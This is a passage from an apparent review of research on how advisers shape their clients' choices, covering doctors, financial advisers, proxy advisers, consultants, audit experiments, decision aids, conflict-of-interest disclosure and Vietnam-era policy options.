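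A doctor's sincere advice is not power in Bachrach and Baratz's narrow sense, because the doctor threatens nobody, but it is power in Lukes's later sense, which does not depend on motive. Lukes's condition that people could have found out what their actions would do distinguishes a doctor who recommends an operation before anyone has studied it from one who recommends it without having read the trials showing that it is useless. The second doctor could have known better, so his sincerity does not remove his responsibility.

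The informed-principal test works badly for beliefs of this kind, because a patient who is a doctor learned them at the same medical schools as her own doctor. In *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (2021), Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena compared doctors with other patients in the American military health system. The doctors did only slightly better at getting the care that guidelines recommend and avoiding the care they advise against. This might mean that knowledge protects patients less than the caesarean studies suggest, or that doctors who are patients share their colleagues' mistaken beliefs. Trials of decision aids, which give patients information from outside the consultation, can help separate these explanations.

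Beliefs can also change which options exist. American doctors delivered 11.6 per cent of breech babies (those who come feet or bottom first) by caesarean in 1970 and 80 per cent in 1984. Gruber and Owings cite a 1979 report that obstetricians were by then no longer trained to deliver breech babies vaginally. In the 1980s, an obstetrician who had never learned to do this could not safely offer it, even if the mother was fully informed and he had no interest in the fee.

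## Statistical studies of financial advisers, proxy advisers and consultants

A woman in labour depends on her obstetrician more than most clients depend on an adviser. A saver can think about an investment for a month, an investment fund may vote at thousands of company meetings, and a hospital that hires management consultants has its own managers. If advisers change these clients' decisions too, patients' greater dependence cannot fully explain doctors' influence.

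### How much of a portfolio comes from the adviser

Nearly half of Canadian households use a financial adviser. The adviser typically recommends mutual funds, which pool many savers' money, and earns commission from the funds he sells instead of charging the client directly. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) uses the records of four large Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The records include each client's age, income, occupation, financial knowledge and stated tolerance of risk, which ought to determine how much of her money is in shares rather than something safer.

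Advisers did pay attention to these traits. On average, the clients least willing to take risks held about 40 per cent of their portfolios in shares, and the most willing held about 80 per cent. But all the recorded traits together explained only 12 per cent of the variation between clients in these holdings. Adding the identity of the adviser raised the figure to 30 per cent. For the proportion of money invested in Canadian companies, the client's traits explained 4 per cent of the variation and the adviser's identity explained another 24 percentage points.

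Suppose two clients have the same recorded traits and $100,000 each, but one's adviser is at the 25th percentile in a ranking from most cautious to boldest and the other's is at the 75th. The client with the bolder adviser will have about $20,000 more in shares. An earlier draft by Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) compares this with the gap between clients who call their risk tolerance "low to moderate" and those who call it "high".

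A rival explanation is that cautious people choose cautious advisers, so that the adviser's identity stands in for some unrecorded trait of the client. To check this, the economists followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from those of the old adviser's other clients and towards those of the new adviser's clients.

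The draft also used data on about 1,800 of these clients to separate the adviser's habits from the client's own. Client characteristics that stayed the same from one adviser to the next explained 31 per cent of the variation in the riskiness of their new investments. The adviser alone explained 30 per cent, and the two together explained 47.5 per cent. The client's own tastes therefore mattered about as much as the adviser did. The comparison with recorded traits had hidden this because age and income are poor indicators of what people want.

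This comes close to the option test, since someone else drew up the options and the choices changed. But a client whose adviser retires may still choose the next one. A client who had long wanted to take less risk, but didn't like to leave her adviser, could use his retirement to find a more cautious one. People who stay until their adviser retires may also trust advisers more than other clients do.

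Comparing advisers with one another also shows influence only where advisers differ. If they all recommended the same expensive fund, the adviser's identity would explain nothing, however closely clients followed the advice. In their draft, Foerster and colleagues used a change in the law to address this problem. From 2001, dealers in mutual funds and their advisers had to register and meet new financial standards everywhere in Canada except Quebec. Households outside Quebec became about 10 per cent less likely to use an adviser, and from this Foerster and colleagues estimated that an adviser raises a household's share of risky assets by 30 percentage points. The estimate applies only to households that stopped using an adviser, or never started, because of the rule. It also assumes that nothing else changed differently in Quebec, although share prices were falling in those years and Quebec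 savers may have reacted differently from other Canadians.

More risk normally brings higher returns, so this influence could have made clients richer. If shares earn 6 per cent a year more than safe assets, as the draft assumed, holding 30 percentage points more in shares adds 1.8 per cent a year. But advised clients paid 1.7 per cent a year more in fees than they would have for a fund that adjusts its mix of assets automatically as the saver ages. On these figures, advisers greatly changed clients' decisions, and clients bore the extra risk while the higher fees offset nearly all of the extra return.

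### Advisers who follow their own advice

A broker on commission can earn more by recommending expensive funds. If that explains his advice, he should recommend those funds to clients but buy cheap ones for himself. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) could test this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* because their records from two Canadian firms included the advisers' own accounts. The records covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013.

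The advisers bought similar funds for themselves. Their own funds charged an average of 2.44 per cent a year, and their clients' funds 2.35 per cent. Both groups traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and earned about 3 percentage points a year less, after fees, than a passive benchmark. Advisers also received commission on their own purchases, but adjusting for this left the gap between the two groups close to zero. The advisers went on investing in the same way after they left the industry, which suggests that they did not hold expensive funds just to tell clients they owned them too.

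This is nearly the reverse of what Johnson and Rehavi found in Californian hospitals, where mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans. An adviser who invests for himself is an informed principal, and he wants what he recommends. By the informed-principal test, therefore, the clients' choices look like their own, although those choices cost the clients 3 per cent a year. The test fails here because the advisers wrongly believe that expensive fund managers can beat the market by enough to cover their fees. It fails in the same way for patients who share their doctors' mistaken beliefs.

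In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ending conflicted advice would add a percentage point a year to the returns on retirement savings. Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that banning commissions, as Britain and Australia have done, may help savers less than policymakers hope. Their conclusion follows for the advisers in their data, but it doesn't show that commissions have no influence on advice. Other research, which Foerster and colleagues cite, found that brokers sell more of the funds that pay them higher commissions. Commissions may also affect who stays in the job, since someone who stopped believing in expensive funds would find it hard to go on selling them. Canadian financial firms, which had an interest in the question, supplied the data and C$55,000 towards the research.

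Some of the bad decisions may not have come from advisers, since people who invest without advice also chase past returns and trade too much. The evidence that financial advisers influence their clients is weaker than one would expect from the fees. An adviser's own habits predicted his clients' habits, but the correlations ranged only from 0.12 to 0.31.

### Firms that tell shareholders how to vote

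Unlike savers, pension funds, insurers and mutual funds employ professionals, but many still buy advice on how to vote at company meetings from firms called proxy advisers. These firms recommend how to vote on directors, mergers and executives' pay but hold no votes themselves. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), covers almost 40,000 meetings a year in 115 countries, and its main rival is Glass Lewis. Some investors have recently begun to use AI tools instead of proxy advisers.

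American funds have a duty to vote in their investors' interests, but each one usually owns too little of a company for its vote to change the result. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2013) gives an average holding of 0.3 per cent. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, said that a fund could meet its duty by following an independent adviser's voting policy. Funds therefore have good reason to buy advice, but little reason to pay for very good advice. The paper lists several fund managers that voted with ISS more than 99 per cent of the time.

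The best evidence on how much proxy advisers matter comes from "say-on-pay" votes, which most large American companies have had to hold since January 2011. Proxy advisers recommend how shareholders should vote on what the company pays its executives, but the result does not bind the board.

Malenko and Shen (2018), a study published in 2016 and sent to the Commission two years later, examined 2,020 shareholder votes on pay plans held in 2010 and 2011. Plans that ISS supported received 93 per cent of the vote on average, and plans that it opposed received 69 per cent. ISS had argued that such gaps are weak evidence of its influence, because it and many investors have similar ideas about good practice and might both object to an excessive pay plan.

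Malenko and Shen got round this by using a rule that ISS applied in those two years. ISS looked closely at a chief executive's pay only if the company's shareholder returns were below its industry median over both one year and three years. Companies just below the median were much like those just above it but got much closer scrutiny. ISS opposed about 25 per cent of pay plans at companies just below the median and about 10 per cent at those just above it.

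On their graph, support was about 5 percentage points lower just below the same line, and negative recommendations were about 20 points more common. If the recommendations caused the whole drop, each one lowered a company's support by 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25 points. Their regressions on the 403 votes closest to the line produced about the same estimate.

In 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, support no longer fell at the line, and it did not fall there in votes on directors either. This suggests that shareholders were not using the industry median as a warning sign themselves. The study's weakness is its small sample. Only 175 of the 403 companies were below the line, and a 15-point rise in their chance of opposition comes to about 26 extra negative recommendations. Malenko (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, also warned that the method can't measure the effect on other kinds of vote,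 on companies far from the line, or in later years.

The simple gap in shareholder support between plans ISS supported and plans it opposed was also about 25 points. If ISS and the shareholders had been reacting separately to the same bad plans, this gap would have been larger than the effect at the cutoff. Malenko and Shen suggest that large shareholders may study each company while ISS applies one approach to all of them, so its recommendations have little to do with what those shareholders find. The effect was stronger in companies whose shareholders were mostly institutions with small holdings or short-term interests, which have the least reason to do their own research.

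Other estimates differ widely. *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, by Choi, Fisch and Kahan, puts the effect of an ISS recommendation at 6 to 10 per cent of votes after controlling for other factors that matter to investors. Malenko and Shen say this estimate assumes that, without ISS, institutions would vote as individual investors do. Larcker and Tayan (2024) review the research and conclude that the degree of influence "is not established". One study they cite found that ISS opposition was associated with a 51 per cent difference in support among institutions but only 2 per cent among individuals. The most believable estimate for pay votes near the line in 2010 and 2011 is 25 points, because it is the only one based on recommendations that differed for an almost arbitrary reason.

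A proxy adviser that moves a quarter of the votes rarely changes the outcome. Only 29 of the 256 pay plans that ISS opposed failed to get a majority. But a typical plan that loses 25 points drops from about 93 per cent support to about 68, and ISS's guidelines say that it may recommend voting against directors if the board does not respond adequately to support below 70 per cent. A director who ignores ISS's opposition to a plan therefore risks losing his seat. This threat gives a proxy adviser power, in Bachrach and Baratz's narrow sense, over boards that never hired it, but it has only influence over the funds that pay for its advice.

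Dey, Starkweather and White (2024), in *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, studied companies near the level of shareholder support at which the proxy adviser ISS begins to review how a board deals with its shareholders. Companies that came under review quickly started talking to shareholders more, especially where directors were more likely to lose ISS's support, and the increase lasted.

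### Boards that give way before the vote

In March 2011 the Walt Disney Company asked its shareholders to ignore ISS, which had recommended a vote against its pay plan. Sixteen days later Disney removed the feature ISS objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day. Larcker and colleagues found twelve companies that changed their plans, or promised to, after publishing them. ISS had recommended votes against nine of the twelve plans, and then reversed those recommendations.

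Many more companies changed their plans early. In the eight months before publishing their plans, 275 of the 2,008 companies due to hold a vote in 2011 announced changes that the proxy advisers were known to favour, such as linking share awards to performance or cutting what executives would receive in a takeover. If ISS then supports the plan and shareholders approve it, the record contains no dispute, because the board never put forward the plan it would have preferred. The disagreement test would detect the nine reversals but none of the changes at these 275 companies.

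This is the "rule of anticipated reactions" again, with the adviser in the place of Congress. The shareholders are the adviser's principals, and by the time they vote, the adviser's published policies have already influenced the only option in front of them.

To account for boards that would have made these changes anyway, Larcker and colleagues compared 733 announcements about pay from before the first votes with a random sample of the same size from earlier years. Changes the advisers favoured appeared in 40.5 per cent of the announcements before the votes and 27.3 per cent of the earlier ones, a difference of roughly 100 announcements. Before the first votes, these changes were more common in companies whose pay looked high for their performance and in companies whose shareholders tended to follow ISS. Neither pattern appeared in the earlier years. Companies that made the changes were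 less likely to receive a negative recommendation. In a separate survey, over 70 per cent of directors and executives said that proxy advisers' policies or guidance had influenced their pay plans.

It is harder to tell whether the boards feared proxy advisers or the shareholders themselves. A low vote can also bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and a board that expected its shareholders to object would make many of the same changes without proxy advisers. The pattern among companies whose shareholders follow ISS is some evidence that the adviser mattered, but those shareholders may also be the ones who care most about pay. Other companies avoided the rule by holding their annual meetings in the last few days before it took effect. The number that did so rose sharply, to 37 in 2011.

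Larcker and colleagues also concluded that the changes hurt shareholders. Share prices fell by an average of 0.44 per cent for each change that the advisers favoured on the day it was announced, but did not fall after similar announcements in earlier years. Their evidence for harm is weaker than their evidence for anticipation. The difference between the two periods is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Nearly all the extra changes before the votes concerned payments to executives after a takeover. Announcements of these rose from 23 to 117, but share prices fell by only 0.10 per cent after them. The larger falls came after new share awards and cash bonuses, which companies were already introducing at almost the same rate before votes were required. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* reports that proxy advisers' influence changes companies' policies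 without harming shareholders on balance, and may benefit them where no shareholder is large enough to do its own research.

### Consultants and the next contract

A management consultant who finishes one project is well placed to point out the need for another, because he has spent months inside the organisation, knows its managers, and has seen what else is wrong. If this leads clients to buy more advice than they otherwise would, it resembles supplier-induced demand in medicine.

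Researchers have tested whether advisers shape what decision-makers want by studying the English National Health Service, whose hospitals belong to public bodies called trusts. A sample of 120 trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year each on consultants between 2008 and 2013, according to the University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy*. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) used four years of data and found that trusts that used consultants became less efficient and tended to go on to use more consultants, a pattern the researchers call "demand inflation". A shortage of managers does not seem to explain this demand, since the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS* reports that trusts with more managers used consultants the most. It also reports that patients' ratings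 of their care were no better where trusts used consultants more.

*Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good, but keep getting rehired*, by Sturdy and Kirkpatrick, includes another explanation from the consultants' trade association, that trusts in financial trouble are more likely to look for outside help. A trust that runs a deficit for four years may hire consultants every year and look inefficient throughout, even if every report was worth the money. Gruber and Owings used a fall in births that obstetricians had not caused to show what happened when doctors needed work. The study of trusts has no such event. It would be more convincing if, say, a consultancy had closed its health business and its former clients had then bought less advice overall, although their finances were no better.

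The researchers also suggested that trusts may hire consultants to "justify or force through existing decisions", according to *Management consultants make trusts less efficient, study finds*, published by MiP, a trade union for health service managers. For example, a chief executive who has already decided to merge two departments may want an outside report to show her board. The consultant then has no influence over her, though he may have some over the board. The accounts show the same payment to the firm whether or not the consultant influenced her decision.

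Paolo Buonanno and Matteo Galizzi looked for induced demand among Italian lawyers, who may earn more if a client decides to sue. They compared the number of civil lawsuits and lawyers across court districts and found that more lawyers led to more litigation, even after they tried to allow for lawyers moving to places where people already sued a lot. The design is close to Fuchs's study of surgeons, so it faces Dranove and Wehner's objection that the same approach also implies, implausibly, that obstetricians cause births. The effect could be larger for lawsuits than for operations, because when a lawyer persuades a client to sue, the other side usually needs a lawyer too.

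### Clients who choose advisers who agree with them

The clients in these studies could all have chosen other advisers, so they may have picked ones who already shared their views, as a minister does when hiring a like-minded special adviser. A saver who likes Canadian companies may pick a broker who likes them too, and a hospital chief executive who wants to close a ward can hire a firm that usually recommends closures.

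Shareholders can choose between proxy advisers that give different advice. Larcker and colleagues found that Glass Lewis opposed 21 per cent of pay plans in 2011 and ISS 13 per cent. The two gave the same recommendation 79 per cent of the time, but mostly because both approve of most plans. When at least one objected, both did in only 22.5 per cent of cases. How a fund votes on a disputed plan therefore depends heavily on which adviser it has hired. If its managers chose Glass Lewis because they already thought executives were overpaid, the strict votes that follow are their own policy, and the adviser only works out the details.

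Choi and colleagues think much of ISS's influence is of this kind, because it collects the facts that its subscribers consider important. ISS consults investors when it writes its policies, but an earlier study that Larcker and colleagues cite found that it uses a good deal of discretion in turning their answers into rules.

This objection is weaker against Malenko and Shen's result than against the others. No fund can have hired ISS because it treats companies one place below the median differently from those one place above it, so shared views do not explain why votes changed there. But shared views may explain why the funds were following ISS at all. A fund may have decided that ISS is right often enough, and that checking its work on thousands of companies would cost more than the mistakes. In Wouter Dessein's model, a minister signs whatever a slightly biased expert sends her for much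 the same reason. The 25 points would then measure how much of the decision the funds have chosen to leave to ISS, and they could take it back by cancelling their subscriptions.

Forced changes of adviser, which Linnainmaa and colleagues also used, provide some similar evidence about savers. They show that a client's investments change with her adviser, but they show less about what she wanted beforehand. The new adviser may have talked her out of firm views, or given her views where she had none. Trading records cannot distinguish these cases because they begin with her purchase and omit the conversation before it. Researchers who send undercover clients to advisers can hear such conversations and choose the adviser themselves.

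## Field experiments with advisers and clients

Some experiments send undercover clients, who pretend to want advice, to advisers chosen at random. Researchers write the clients' stories and know beforehand what good advice would be. These experiments show how good the advice was, but not whether real clients would have followed it, because the undercover clients usually leave without buying anything. Trials that change what real patients know can show more about whether people follow advice, because they record what the patients choose.

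### A patient who needed no fillings

In 2016, for *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent the same man for a check-up with 180 dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich, drawn at random from a list of 865. A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The man had early decay in one tooth that had not gone deeper than the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, and in the judgement of four dentists who helped the researchers, it needed no filling. He gave every dentist the same x-ray and asked for a diagnosis, and for a cost estimate if the dentist proposed treatment.

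Fifty of the dentists, or 28 per cent, recommended at least one filling. According to a 2017 draft of the paper, they proposed between one and six each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550), and named 13 different teeth in total. If they had only been too quick to fill early decay, most would have named the same tooth. Some must have misread the x-ray or recommended unnecessary fillings to get more work, but one patient's visits are not enough to tell which.

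The dentists who recommended fillings had more free time. They could offer an appointment after about 6 working days on average, compared with nearly 10 for the others. McGuire and Pauly's model predicts something similar, since a dentist with few bookings needs the income more. But the researchers did not choose which dentists had free time, and some may have had it because patients already thought they were bad dentists. Practice owners, who keep the profits, were about 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling than other dentists, although the evidence for this difference was weak.

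The number of dentists in the neighbourhood made no clear difference. Waiting times varied widely both in areas with many dentists and in areas with few, so the density of dentists was a poor guide to whether a particular dentist was short of patients. This is another reason to doubt studies like Fuchs's, which relied on the number of surgeons in an area.

In half the visits, chosen at random, the patient said that he had uploaded his x-ray to a website where dentists give diagnoses, had no answer yet, and was curious whether the two opinions would match. Of the 90 dentists who heard this, 24 recommended unnecessary fillings, compared with 26 of the 90 who did not, so the experiment does not show that the prospect of a second opinion keeps dentists honest. With so few visits, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

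A real second opinion might work better than the mention of one. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may not have thought the website made the patient much better informed, or may have expected they could justify their own advice whatever it said. A patient who arrived with a written diagnosis from another dentist would be harder to persuade. Mimra also co-wrote a laboratory study which found that second opinions can reduce overtreatment.

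The patient's clothes seemed to matter more. When he did not mention the website, 17 of 45 dentists recommended fillings if he was plainly dressed, but only 9 of 45 if he wore expensive clothes and accessories. This is surprising, because a richer patient can more easily afford unnecessary work. Dentists may have thought the well-dressed patient was better informed, or more likely to come back and so worth treating well. When he mentioned the website, 12 of 45 dentists recommended fillings in each set of clothes.

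### Savers with good and bad portfolios

An adviser who wants commission has a reason to correct some of a client's mistakes and leave others alone. A saver who keeps moving money into whatever did well last year pays a fee each time, so the adviser gains from her mistake. A saver who holds cheap index funds, which follow the whole market, is making no mistake but earns the adviser very little.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors, posing as clients, on 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some auditors presented portfolios that chased past returns, some presented low-fee, diversified portfolios, and others held too many shares in their own employer. Advisers often failed to correct clients' mistakes and encouraged those that suited their own interests, such as chasing past returns. They also recommended actively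 managed funds, which charge more, to clients who already had a low-fee, diversified portfolio. They encouraged clients to buy managed funds in about half the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten.

The portfolio of employer's shares is a weak test of bias, because a good adviser and a greedy one would both tell the client to sell. The index funds are a better test, since the best advice was to keep them. But the advisers may have believed that managed funds were better. The Canadian advisers whom Linnainmaa and colleagues studied bought expensive funds for themselves, and an auditor would have heard the same recommendation from them as from advisers who recommended such funds only for the money.

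The result may also be partly due to the auditors being new clients. An adviser who hopes to win a client may not want to begin by telling her that her recent purchases were foolish. He might have corrected her at a later meeting, or he might have gone on agreeing with her for years. The experiment cannot settle this, because each auditor met the adviser as a stranger. It also falls just short of meeting the disagreement test, because although advisers argued against the index funds that some clients held, we cannot tell how many real savers would have given way.

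### Patients who know one useful fact

Doctors in Chinese hospitals often earned money when patients bought medicine at the hospital pharmacy. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, sent pairs of simulated patients with the same flu-like symptoms to the same doctors. One patient in each pair asked a question that showed she knew when antibiotics were appropriate, and the other only described her symptoms. The doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64 per cent of the patients who asked nothing and 39 per cent of those who asked the question. The patients who asked also received cheaper prescriptions and heard more about side effects.

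Because each doctor saw both patients, differences between doctors cannot explain the gap. But a doctor could have taken the question to mean that the patient did not want antibiotics, as well as that she was well informed, and agreed in order to please her. The researchers could not make a patient appear informed without having her say something, and in real consultations patients who know more usually say so.

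The kind of knowledge patients needed may explain why one question helped in China but a website did not help in Zurich. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that antibiotics are useless against flu in any patient, so someone who has learned this can apply it to herself. Whether a tooth needs a filling depends on that tooth, and a patient can't look it up. This suggests that general knowledge protects clients best where a simple rule covers most cases. Savers who know that high fees reduce returns are in a similar position to the patients in China, unless an adviser tells them that their case is special.

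### Advisers with nothing to sell

The doctors might have prescribed too many antibiotics because of patients' demands, their own belief that the drugs worked, or the money. To separate these explanations, Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, again used simulated patients but removed the doctor's financial incentive in some visits. They concluded that the main cause was money, not patients' demands. They also found that a gift as small as a pen could change how doctors behaved, so removing commission would not remove every outside influence on them.

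Fangwen Lu ran a similar experiment with patients who needed medicine for chronic conditions. Her testers varied whether they said they had insurance and whether they planned to buy the drugs at the hospital. When doctors could expect a share of the price, they wrote prescriptions that cost 43 per cent more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. When the testers said they would buy the drugs elsewhere, insurance made no significant difference to the cost. The doctors had the same medical knowledge in both cases, so their beliefs about treatment are unlikely to explain the gap.

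These experiments show what happens when one patient takes her prescription somewhere else. A law that stopped all hospitals from selling drugs would cost doctors much more, and they might make up the loss by ordering scans or tests, as American heart surgeons operated more after Medicare cut their fees.

Advisers who no longer profit from what they recommend may also make less effort. Jishnu Das and colleagues sent test patients to public and private clinics in India and reported in 2016 that 70 per cent of the providers gave some unnecessary treatment, with high rates in both kinds of clinic. Doctors who worked in both gave better care in their private practices, although they had more to gain there from selling treatment. This may be because private patients can leave a doctor who makes little effort.

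### Informing real patients

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains a decision, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out what matters to her. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). The trials covered 71 decisions, from heart treatment to joint replacement, and compared aids with usual care, which ranged from general information to nothing.

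People who received an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also less likely to leave the decision to the doctor. The reviewers were confident about these results, and somewhat less confident that aids made people 75 per cent more likely to reach a choice that fitted their informed values. Aids did not change how often people regretted their decisions. Consultations in which doctors used an aid lasted about a minute and a half longer.

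The effect on surgery is smaller and less certain. In the 2017 edition of the review, by Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 18 trials covered 3,844 patients who were considering major elective surgery. Patients who received an aid were 14 per cent less likely to choose surgery, with a margin of error from a 25 per cent reduction to no change. The reduction became clearer when the reviewers left out one trial about preventive breast removal for women with a high genetic risk of cancer. There may be good reasons to treat that decision separately, but a result that depends on leaving out a trial should be read with some caution. Niburski, Guadagno and colleagues (2020), in *Shared decision making in surgery*, also reported that patients who shared in the decision had less surgery, although many of the 148 studies they reviewed were not randomised.

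Suppose 50 out of 100 patients choose a knee replacement after an ordinary consultation. If aids reduce this by 14 per cent, only 43 would choose it after using one. Patients were assigned the aid at random, so the two groups should have had similar knees, temperaments and surgeons. The seven extra patients who chose surgery without the aid must therefore have done so partly because of what they had or had not heard in the consultation. This is the informed-principal test run as an experiment, which avoids the main weakness of comparing ordinary patients with patients who are doctors.

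The test shows that ordinary advice had shaped the choice, but not that the surgeon meant it to. He may have recommended the operation too warmly, or lacked the time to explain that exercise and painkillers often help. Decision aids add facts about the operation and may also add options to the list, so a trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Patients who have used an aid may also ask the surgeon harder questions and so hear different advice.

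Fees do not seem to be the whole explanation. After Group Health, a health plan in Washington State, introduced decision aids for hip and knee patients, David Arterburn and colleagues found that hip operations fell by 26 per cent and knee operations by 38 per cent over six months. Its surgeons were mostly on salaries and did not gain by operating. The study compared rates before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed. But it suggests that even where surgeons do not gain by operating, patients can have operations they would turn down if they knew more, perhaps because surgeons believe the operations are worthwhile.

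### The influence of whoever writes the aid

The people who write a decision aid are advisers too. They decide which options to include, which harms to mention first, and whether to write that 3 patients in 100 get an infection or that 97 do not. If they leave out a treatment they have a low opinion of, the patient is in the same position as a minister whose officials dropped the cheap method of resurfacing. An insurer that pays for operations might prefer a leaflet that emphasizes the risks of surgery.

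The people who write a decision aid also influence the standard used to judge it in trials. They may ask a patient how much she minds pain on the stairs or six weeks off work, but not how she feels about depending on her daughter for a month. If she then makes a choice that fits the values they asked about, it is recorded as a success, even if the questions persuaded her that pain was what mattered. According to Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, none of the trials measured whether patients got the health outcomes they preferred, which would have been a more independent check.

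Some evidence suggests that aids do not simply push people away from treatment. In the 2017 edition, patients with diabetes who used an aid were more likely to start a new medicine, although this finding came from four small trials. Authors with a general bias against treatment would not have produced both results, but they might still have favoured whatever the specialists in each field recommend.

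A trial could measure the influence of the people who write decision aids by giving different patients aids on the same operation from a surgeons' association, an insurer and a patients' group. If all three groups of patients made similar choices, the facts probably influenced them more than the writers did. If the choices differed, the aids would have replaced one adviser's influence with another's. Patients can at least reread a leaflet, show it to someone else and compare it with a rival one, which they cannot do with a surgeon's spoken advice.

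### Admitting a conflict of interest

Many rules require advisers to tell clients about payments that might bias their advice. Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that this should help, because a client who knows how biased her adviser is can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

In an experiment with about 150 students at an American university, estimators judged the value of the coins in several jars. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and received a suggested figure from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Half of the estimators advised by the second group knew how their adviser was paid.

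| Adviser's pay depended on | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, and the estimator did not know | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, and the estimator knew | $24 | $18 |

Estimators took about $6 off the suggestion when they knew about the advisers' conflict of interest, and about $3 when they did not. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimates still went up. Estimators earned less when they knew about the conflict, and the advisers earned more.

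Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure. They may expect the client to discount what they say, as the official does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also feel freer to mislead a client who has been warned, as if the warning had fulfilled their duty to her. An adviser who exaggerated only to offset the discounting would stop if he thought the client had ignored the disclosure, but one who felt excused might continue. The same three researchers published further experiments with similar results in 2011.

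Other researchers have found different effects of disclosure. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure made advisers no less truthful and clients no more suspicious. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure worked better when clients could punish an adviser, even at some cost to themselves. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it turned it down more often, and then gave better advice. Sah later found that disclosure can make advice less biased if it reminds advisers that their profession expects them to put clients first.

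These results are less contradictory than they look. In the coin experiment, the advisers could not refuse the payment, had no professional standards to uphold, and would never meet the estimator again. Most real advisers have a reputation to protect, and many can refuse a payment. The coin experiment may therefore apply better to people who sell holiday timeshares than to family doctors.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more obliged to follow his advice because refusing would imply that they thought him corrupt. The pressure eased when they heard about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. A patient whose surgeon tells her face to face that he owns shares in the company that makes the implant may find it awkward to ask for a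 different one.

In a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, Susannah Rose and colleagues sent letters to 1,903 patients before their appointments. Some of the letters described the doctor's payments from industry. Patients who received this information were more likely to know about the payments, but they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and kept their appointments as often. Either the payments did not worry these patients or the patients could not judge whether to worry. The study did not measure whether the doctors' advice changed.

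### Which remedies have the best evidence

Of the four remedies, informing the client has the strongest evidence. Many randomised trials show that decision aids make patients more knowledgeable, and a smaller number show that some patients then choose differently. In the antibiotic experiment, doctors gave different advice to patients who seemed to know more. The evidence is weakest where the right answer depends on details that only the expert can see, such as one tooth on an x-ray. The evidence also depends on who supplies the information.

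Separating advice from sale ranks second. The experiments in China changed the adviser's incentive directly, and his advice changed as a result, an effect that studies of decision aids cannot show. But there are only a few such experiments, all in Chinese hospitals, and each removed the incentive for a single visit. Separation would also do little to change the advice of people who sincerely believe in what they recommend, like the Canadian brokers.

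There is less evidence for second opinions. Theory and laboratory experiments support them, but the dentists responded little to a patient who only said he was seeking one. This does not show that actually getting a second opinion is useless. A second dentist who does not expect to do the work has less reason to recommend it, so second opinions may help mainly when they also separate advice from treatment.

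Disclosure comes last because the many tests of it have produced conflicting results. It also costs advisers and regulators the least of the four, which may be why it is so common. It has worked best in experiments where it gave advisers a reason to change their behavior before meeting the client, for example by turning down the payment. Rules that make advisers publish their payments in advance, where employers and rivals can read them, are therefore more promising than a brief disclosure at the start of a consultation.

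## Case histories of advisers in government

Researchers cannot assign presidents to advisers at random or study their advice with undercover clients, so historians learn about advice at the top of government from memoranda, memoirs and interviews, most of them American and many about war. Unlike hospital bills and trading accounts, these records often show who wrote the options and what the writers hoped would happen.

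### Vietnam and the option in the middle

In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts wrote that officials gave presidents papers "loaded with false options". The papers put humiliating defeat at one end, total war at the other, and "Option B" in between. *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (The National Interest, 2013), which quotes the passage, adds that the middle option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment, presented each time as the only reasonable choice.

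In Romer and Rosenthal's model of the take-it-or-leave-it offer, officials get more of what they want when the fallback is worse. The officials who wrote about Vietnam could get the same effect by describing the fallback as worse. A president who believes that the alternative to more troops is humiliation will accept a large increase, and a paragraph about total war makes the increase look restrained. The choice came back every few months, and each time the president could compare the new request with these two extremes and lose sight of where the war had stood at the start. American forces in Vietnam grew in such steps from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than 530,000 four years later.

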